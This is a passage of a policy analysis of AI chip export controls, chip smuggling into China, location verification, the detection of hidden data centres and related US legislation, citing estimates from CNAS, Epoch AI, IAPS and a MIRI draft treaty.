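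BIS can also carry out an end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and in use as promised. It has only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Inside China, a bilateral agreement and Chinese law reportedly limit what these officers may investigate.

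Most of the work therefore falls on the companies, which have little reason to do it thoroughly. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know about a violation. Grunewald and Fist conclude that the law encourages companies to do only the minimum needed to avoid penalties.

A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely places for chips to be diverted. (It also restricts shipments to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.) Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these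 reports must list the parties, destination, product, quantity and date. They provide some of the information a chip register would need, but they don't show where the chips are a year after the sale.

### Sales to China in late 2026

While pursuing smugglers, the US government also loosened the rules for legal sales. In July 2025 it lifted its restrictions on the H20, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

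*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that Nvidia still took in $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Blackwell chips remained banned there. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would put that ban into law for at least 18 months and make it harder for a president to relax the rules.

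The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would allow it with American permission. Servicing gives the supplier some influence over a machine and some knowledge of it long after the sale.

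### How many chips were smuggled

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Their range is wide, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The figure comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases, most of which journalists uncovered by interviewing sellers. Part of it works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how many sellers are active in the Chinese market for smuggled chips.
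2. Estimate how many chips each one handles in a year.
3. Give each estimate a range, draw values from both ranges many times, and multiply them to get a spread of possible totals.

Epoch AI, which reused this method, gives the ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Values near the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, give 120,000, close to the published median. Most of the uncertainty is about how many chips a typical seller sells, and a smuggler talking to a reporter may exaggerate.

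The CNAS paper offers other evidence that many chips reached China despite the controls. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Only two of the 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, but China could have bought many of the chips used for the other models legally, before the controls or through gaps in them. The paper says at one point that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000.

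Smuggling supplied an estimated 1 to 40 per cent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 per cent. With a range this wide, the people responsible for the policy could not tell whether the controls had hardly leaked or had largely failed.

Epoch AI later estimated that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It started from a list of alleged cases that add up to nearly 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The result depends mostly on the second adjustment. For example, 100,000 known chips imply a total of 125,000 if investigators catch 80 per cent of smuggling, but a million if they catch 10 per cent. Epoch AI's middle guess of 25 per cent for the detection rate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud,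 which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

Its second method, based on Chinese sellers, gave a similar answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use some of the same news reports and the second takes its inputs from CNAS. Another published estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, also starts from the CNAS figure, and nobody has yet made an independent measurement.

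If each of the 880,000 chips approved for legal sale to Chinese buyers had the power of an H200, their combined computing power would have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips ever smuggled.

### The main cases

Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The larger involves unproven US charges against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that couldn't store or use so many, and allege that brokers then passed most of the servers to China. However, the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025.

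The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. That left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Some could have been in storage or at other sites, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintains that Nvidia has counted all its chips at Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

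Other cases are smaller but similar. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 over chips that allegedly travelled through Thailand and Malaysia. A letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee published in 2026, cites another case over exports and attempted exports of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Singapore arrested three men in 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

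Grunewald describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company legally imports the chips into a third country, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. The export papers can be accurate up to the first delivery, so checking them more carefully would often reveal nothing. A single visit may not help either. Nvidia sent staff to check that one order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance maker was properly installed because the order was so large, yet Epoch AI counts those chips as smuggled.

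Public trade records show only fragments of this traffic. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of certain Nvidia chips moving along regional routes, excluding Megaspeed's purchases. Researchers have had more success with chips in Russian weapons, but only because they could inspect weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had recovered, and nobody is collecting servers from Chinese data centres for similar inspection.

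### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could supply better evidence by answering a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a method that relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip is replying.
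3. The server measures how long the signed reply took to arrive.

The signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that replies after *t* seconds can be no further away than

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Light travels at roughly two thirds of that speed in ordinary optical fibre, so real replies take longer.

Suppose a company in Singapore says it still has its chips, and a server in the city gets a reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, or about 500 if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the full speed of light. The chip is therefore not in Shenzhen, but it could be in Singapore or across the border in Malaysia.

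A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the method can confirm that a chip is outside China much more securely than it can establish the chip's exact location. This is also why the method needs a server near each data centre. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so to rule out China, a chip there would have to sign and return its reply to a local server within about a millisecond.

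A forger near the server would need the chip's secret key, and forwarding the message to the real chip in China would add the delay that the test measures. However, some schemes estimate distance from typical internet speeds rather than the speed of light, and a cheat could defeat these schemes with a private fibre line that has no other traffic on it. GPS is a weaker check because satellite signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and someone can fake them with equipment costing about $200.

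IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The estimates are evidently for different systems, but even the highest is only about a tenth of the value of the appliance maker's H100 order.

The test can locate a chip only if the chip responds, which it cannot do without power or an internet connection. A chip that does not respond may be broken, in a warehouse, on a network that its owner keeps offline for security, or in China.

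Inspectors can still use missing replies to decide where to look if they have a list of all the chips sold. Suppose that a company bought 10,000 chips and 9,400 of them reply quickly. Inspectors can then visit and ask to see the other 600, checking the identifiers that the fab burned into them. The visit would still be necessary, but inspectors would only have to account for hundreds of chips instead of counting thousands. If a licence required every chip to reply at regular intervals, a missing reply would be a reason to investigate.

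### What Nvidia already tracks

Nvidia has a commercial tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this tracking. Customers install it on their servers, and it reports each chip's location and condition to an Nvidia cloud service. On 30 November 2026 the company said that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

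The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 100,000 H100s would be less than half of 1 per cent of that. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will apply or exactly how it will check locations during audits. The tool provides cryptographic proof of identity only for Blackwell and later chips, not for the H100 and H200, which made up much of what smugglers moved in 2024.

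When the tool was still voluntary, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. The new requirement formally removes that option for neoclouds. But a shell company that plans to disappear won't worry much about breaking its agreement with Nvidia, so the tool will be more useful for noticing a missing chip than for preventing the sale.

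### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring matters because a company might satisfy the second with ordinary stock records, and some chips have already escaped notice through false stock records.

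Legislators introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Its prospects improved sharply in November, when a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed led its sponsors to push to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. Eastland reports that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December. The defence bill still had to pass for the three to become law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

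The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would rely on whistleblowers rather than signals, paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, the same shares that the US financial regulator offers. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, employers could not punish staff who came forward, and fines would fund the awards. A successful scheme would therefore cost taxpayers little. This approach suits the problem well because a warehouse worker may know about a chip that is switched off and wrongly labelled. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It was not among the three measures cleared for the defence package in December.

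### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia's first concern is security. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips contained hidden functions, and the company replied that they had no kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and shouldn't have one (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Supporters of tracking answer that a delay test needs no kill switch, exposes none of the data on the chip and reveals only a rough location. That is true of the basic scheme, but IAPS itself discusses a possible later step in which a chip would stop working if it couldn't prove its location. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to wonder whether a tracking rule would stay as limited as its first version.

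Industry groups also argued in July 2025 that tracking would be burdensome and might not work, and they wanted a technical review before any law. Some critics thought the bill's 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major chip design changes take two or three years. Supporters of tracking replied that it needs only a software update, since Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary secret keys, and a demonstration on H100s supported this. Nvidia has since decided to make its own tool compulsory. That makes it much harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show that the tool would withstand a determined smuggler.

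The sales at stake are large. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete there. Tracking could also put off buyers elsewhere who don't want a foreign government to know where their chips are. Supporters reply that tracking might increase sales, because officials who can check where chips end up have less reason to refuse licences for whole countries. The licensing rule for Malaysia and its neighbours is an example of officials restricting sales to whole countries because they can't make that check.

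The hardest dispute is over whether controls speed up China's own chip industry. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that Beijing treats the controls as economic coercion and has promised to protect its interests. Critics say the controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for domestic chips and a strong reason to improve them. Supporters point out that those chips remain far behind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, says Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for the H20 was around 1.8 million.

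When the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports, which suggests that its push for self-sufficiency does not depend on America refusing to sell. But the earlier controls may have convinced China that it could not rely on American chips. Nobody can observe how fast China's industry would have grown without the controls, so their effect could be large or small.

This objection applies mainly to restricting chips. Someone could think the restrictions are a mistake and still want to know where chips are. But the objection also applies to tracking if tracking drives buyers to Huawei, because American tracking software would provide no information about Huawei's chips.

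### What officials could not see, and what they did not pursue

The cases suggest that officials can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips for more complicated reasons than hardware being almost as hard to follow as software.

Part of the trouble was that BIS had very few people checking where chips went. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked for $313 million for the following year. Its spending on enforcement had fallen in real terms even as its duties grew, and as of May 2024 it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. More officers could have visited more warehouses without any new technology, and a larger budget would be a cheap way to find out how much of the smuggling is preventable.

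Officials sometimes noticed the problem and still did not stop it. American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in June 2025 Nvidia put the company on a list of those it would not sell to. The US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce did so on 23 November and says it followed proper procedure. Hourly location reports from the chips would not have settled that disagreement, which was partly about how friendly the United States should be towards China.

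Observation also failed, because American officers cannot freely search for chips inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal, and a delay test cannot locate a chip that never responds. More money would help intercept chips in transit, while they are in countries that allow inspections, but it would do little to find those already in China. The size of that hidden stock is unknown, and any future agreement with China would have to start from it.

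## Finding hidden data centres as AI needs fewer chips

An agreement that tracked every new chip would still have to deal with the millions already sold. Many of these are in large, well-known data centres. The hard cases are the sites that somebody wants to keep secret. Searchers could look for outward signs of them, or follow records and people to a building.

### Cooling, power and other outward signs

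AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually stands outdoors. According to TechSpot, the research group Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images partly by the cooling equipment on their roofs or around their edges.

Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how this sign weakens as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, enough to justify cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also serve hospitals,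 hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of air conditioner found in 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Searching only buildings with cooling towers would still leave many to check. If a country had a million smaller commercial buildings (an invented figure) and 3% of them had a tower, as in the United States, searchers would have 30,000 to check. They would need a further sign, such as electricity use. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. However, so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft treaty, suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium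 smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

A government can also easily withhold electricity records, since getting them requires the utility's cooperation. A secret project can also generate its own power, and the generators don't have to be next to the data centre. The owner of Colossus 2, a huge data centre near Memphis, put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI found them, but it had public statements by Elon Musk to work from as well as satellite images.

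Drones show more detail than satellites but need access to the airspace. Vibration sensors can help confirm that an underground site is active, but only if someone has already placed them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster.

### Sales records and people

Under the MIRI draft, each government would collect several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers and compare them with what owners declare. The draft argues that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Officials could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and buy chips from owners of small clusters who would rather sell than move them to a monitored building. They might also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair and hide them. Undercover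 officers could pose as chip dealers, though mostly in their own country, because foreign governments would object.

The drafters rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Their view seems more plausible at the bottom of the range, where one person can run both servers and is unlikely to report them.

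### How small a site can searchers find?

The table compares the two papers' judgements. Its last column uses the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed to show how long a cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training.

| H100-equivalents | Power | MIRI draft | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
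| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to find | Detectable | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Much harder | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Quite difficult, perhaps, below this size | No distinctive outward sign | 117 days |

These are judgements, not results from field trials in which one team hid data centres and another searched for them. The closest thing to a test used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for where the detection limit lies. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may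 be able to find smaller sites.

Outsiders would also struggle to improve on the published work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methods but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

The enforcement breaking point, the size below which a method stops working, is therefore around 10,000 H100-equivalents for a site that nobody is hiding. For deliberately hidden sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say only that searchers can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

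Whether that is good enough depends on how much training compute the agreement allows. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in little more than a day. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the same cluster would need more than three years to reach. The higher limit is far easier to enforce, but it lets everyone train with a thousand times as much compute.

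MIRI's draft would register the largest clusters first. Those above 10,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines roughly match the last column of the table, since a cluster of exactly 1,000 would need 12 days for a banned run. But a cluster of 9,000 would also have until day 10, and it could finish such a run in 1.3 days. The draft is also inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its main text gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which looks optimistic given that the appendix allows two years.

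### Accounting for 20 million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much open research has found. They report that Epoch AI had located the sites of 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to an owner. These figures evidently count H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. One Google TPUv7 chip therefore counts as about 2.3.

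The 15 per cent needs some care. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it refers to 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. The same sites would make up only 12 per cent of 20.2 million, so Koopmanschap and Barten may have applied an old share to a newer total. The figure is also out of date. Epoch AI now lists about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 alone, and almost 4.9 million at the five sites with the most computing power. (The world total has grown too, so this doesn't give a new percentage.)

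The other 85 per cent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. It finds candidates through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then checks them against permits and company documents. A government that could require owners to answer questions would find many more.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips, because nobody followed individual serial numbers. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that revenue among companies such as Microsoft and Amazon using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the results to fit what each company spends on equipment. This is a sensible way to describe the market, but an error of 1 per cent in 15.7 million H100-equivalents is 157,000, which is more than the largest cluster in the table.

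Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also tracks who owns chips, not who rents them, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Still, inspectors could learn about most of the world's AI compute from five companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025.

That leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. For comparison, the MIRI drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

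The limit isn't very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 minutes and 10²⁷ in 12 days. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered so many chips in secret. A single site that size would draw about a gigawatt, nearly as much as Colossus 2, so anyone who wanted to hide the chips would have to spread them across multiple sites.

### Following chips instead of buildings

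In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, mainly because small sites are hard to find. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a state could put such a cluster inside an ordinary data centre. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster.

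They also argue that data centres are the wrong thing to count. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to non-AI work. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would waste most of their time, and would have to ask for access to buildings that run classified government networks. They would be looking for AI chips anyway, and those come from fewer than 20 factories, by Scher and Thiergart's count, so tracking the chips from there would be simpler.

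The argument is convincing for new chips. For chips already sold, tracking has to start from old sales records, and buyers may since have resold the chips or lied about where they were going. Scher and Thiergart accept that governments should also watch the construction of data centres. Barnett adds that governments may make the search harder by stockpiling chips if they expect a ban, or by refusing to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. Starting to track chips early would help, because every year without tracking adds to the stock that searchers have to find later.

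### Training across many sites

Hiding chips in small groups is useful for a large training run only if the groups can work together. The usual way to do this is as follows:

1. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes different examples.
2. Each site works out how its examples would change the model's weights.
3. The sites exchange these changes and average them, so that every copy is the same again.
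4. They repeat the process, often many thousands of times.

The exchange between sites is the bottleneck. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights, each site must send about 200 gigabytes of changes, and the connection carries 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster. Each exchange then takes 64 seconds. If the sites compute for 10 seconds between exchanges, the chips are busy only 14 per cent of the time. If they exchange changes a hundredth as often, the chips are busy 94 per cent of the time. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

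Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centres by 2024, but these were large sites on the company's own fast network. Researchers had tested methods that exchange data between sites less often, mostly on small models. Based on this evidence, Scher and Thiergart expected that a determined state could train a large model across many sites. They reasoned that a state would willingly pay 30 per cent more to use 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000.

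In 2026, Barnett still described training a dangerous model across small, unmonitored clusters as something that better techniques might make possible. Google had good network connections and no need for secrecy, so its experience doesn't settle the matter.

Splitting a cluster of chips among several sites gives searchers more sites to find. If each of 20 sites has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, and the chances are independent, searchers have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. That site's records, staff and network connections may then lead to the others. A state would gain from splitting up a cluster only if the smaller sites were much harder to find than the large one.

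Barnett lists several possible responses. An agreement could limit the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, which would help because each site in the basic method has to hold the whole model. It could also lower the number of chips people may keep unmonitored, though this would require a more intrusive search. Internet providers could look for the regular data transfers that training produces, although a skilled adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could also look for the projects directly.

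### How quickly the target shrinks

Searchers face a further problem even if nobody distributes a training run. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a capability needs *N*₀ chips today and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the number needed after *t* years is

*N* = *N*₀ / *r*ᵗ,

assuming the same type of chip and the same length of run. The table starts from a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and shows how many years pass before smaller clusters are enough.

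| Efficiency gain per year | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and Thiergart use, as do the MIRI drafters. The highest is the top of Barnett's range of published estimates. The rates of 6 and 16 are illustrative values in between.

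The rate is very uncertain. At the lowest estimate, a capability that needs a conspicuous cluster today would reach the breaking point of 10,000 chips in about two years. At the highest, it would do so in under seven months, which is probably too little time for governments to agree on where to send inspectors. All the estimates describe past progress. Future progress may be faster or slower, and a rate measured on ordinary tasks may not apply to a dangerous one.

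Progress can also come in jumps. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. They worry about jumps more than steady gains because a jump would give inspectors little warning that they needed to search for smaller sites.

Better chips add to the problem because they do the same work with less power and heat, which are what electricity meters and satellites detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 a year. A 100-megawatt project would then shrink to 10 megawatts in about a year and a half, compared with 2.1 years from better algorithms alone. But a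 hidden site benefits from more efficient chips only if it gets new ones, so tracking new production would at least remove this part of the problem.

### Whoever has the most chips stays ahead

A common reply is that more efficient training also helps large developers. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer with 100,000 chips will then be able to do what takes 300,000 today. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. It supports the earlier point that whoever has the most chips will build the best models, provided everyone can use the new methods.

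The reply helps when the danger depends on relative strength. In cyber security, for instance, a government with the best model may be able to find and fix weaknesses in its own software before an attacker with a worse model finds them.

Having a better model is little help when any model above a certain level of ability is dangerous. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is still dangerous when a better one exists elsewhere. The better model might help people prepare a defence, but they would have to complete it before the weaker model spread.

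The reply may also fail where finding hidden data centres matters most, under an agreement to stop large training runs. Members' chips would then no longer keep them ahead. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions, a secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, 77 times as many as an honest member could use for a new model. Honest members would still have the models they trained before the agreement, which might keep them ahead for a while.

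### Two years on 16 chips

The MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to declare a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The drafters chose the number partly because searching for anything smaller would be increasingly impractical, and they expect even 16 to be hard to enforce.

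They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the owner gets half of that in practice. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, and a run of 10²⁴ takes

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. With the slower 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent use assumed earlier for large clusters, it would take about five. The draft also requires approval for any run above 10²² operations, but 16 chips can reach that level in a week without anybody noticing.

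The drafters consider a two-year training run somewhat impractical. But the delay offers less protection than it seems to if algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, someone who waited a year before starting would need only eight months to get the same result, and would finish four months earlier than someone who started at once. Someone who started after two years and used the full 10²⁴ operations would get a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train with today's methods. That is more than the drafters' estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models they describe as near the frontier in 2025.

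This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training. The limit of 16 stays meaningful for as long as people obey that ban. If the ban fails, the drafters would have to lower the limit, and they already mention eight as a possibility. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

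## What a complete count of chips would still miss

Even if inspectors knew where every AI chip was and who owned it, they wouldn't know whether an owner had trained a model, what that model could do or who was using the chips. An owner may also have a model that it couldn't have trained on its own, so limiting its training doesn't necessarily limit its AI capability.

### One chip, many uses

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification points out. A company can train a model for three months and then serve it to customers on the same machines, and its entry in a chip register would not change. Some newer chips specialise in inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train on those too, unless the designers deliberately made that impossible.

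The purpose of a training run is even harder to see. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and only the code and data might differ. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But enrichment leaves particles behind, while a chip holds no such trace of its past computations unless something records them.

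### Renting chips in another country

A chip's location doesn't show where its user is. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export under American law, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a controlled chip could therefore rent one abroad.

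Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news article, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips in Indonesia through a deal worth around $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. A signal-delay test would only have confirmed that the chips were in Indonesia. Even if each was only as fast as an H100, together they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 13 days. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has made a similar allegation about the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and data centres in East Asia.

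The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use of chips as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In the meantime, BIS issued its own interim rule on 16 November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the rule's requirements apply only after 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027. Chinese companies were trying to reserve computing capacity abroad before Washington could stop them, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia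 Capacity*.

Nvidia says it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A customer with 100,000 chips could still rent 50,000 to Chinese companies. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because tenants can change from one day to the next or rent through a shell company.

### Copied weights and borrowed answers

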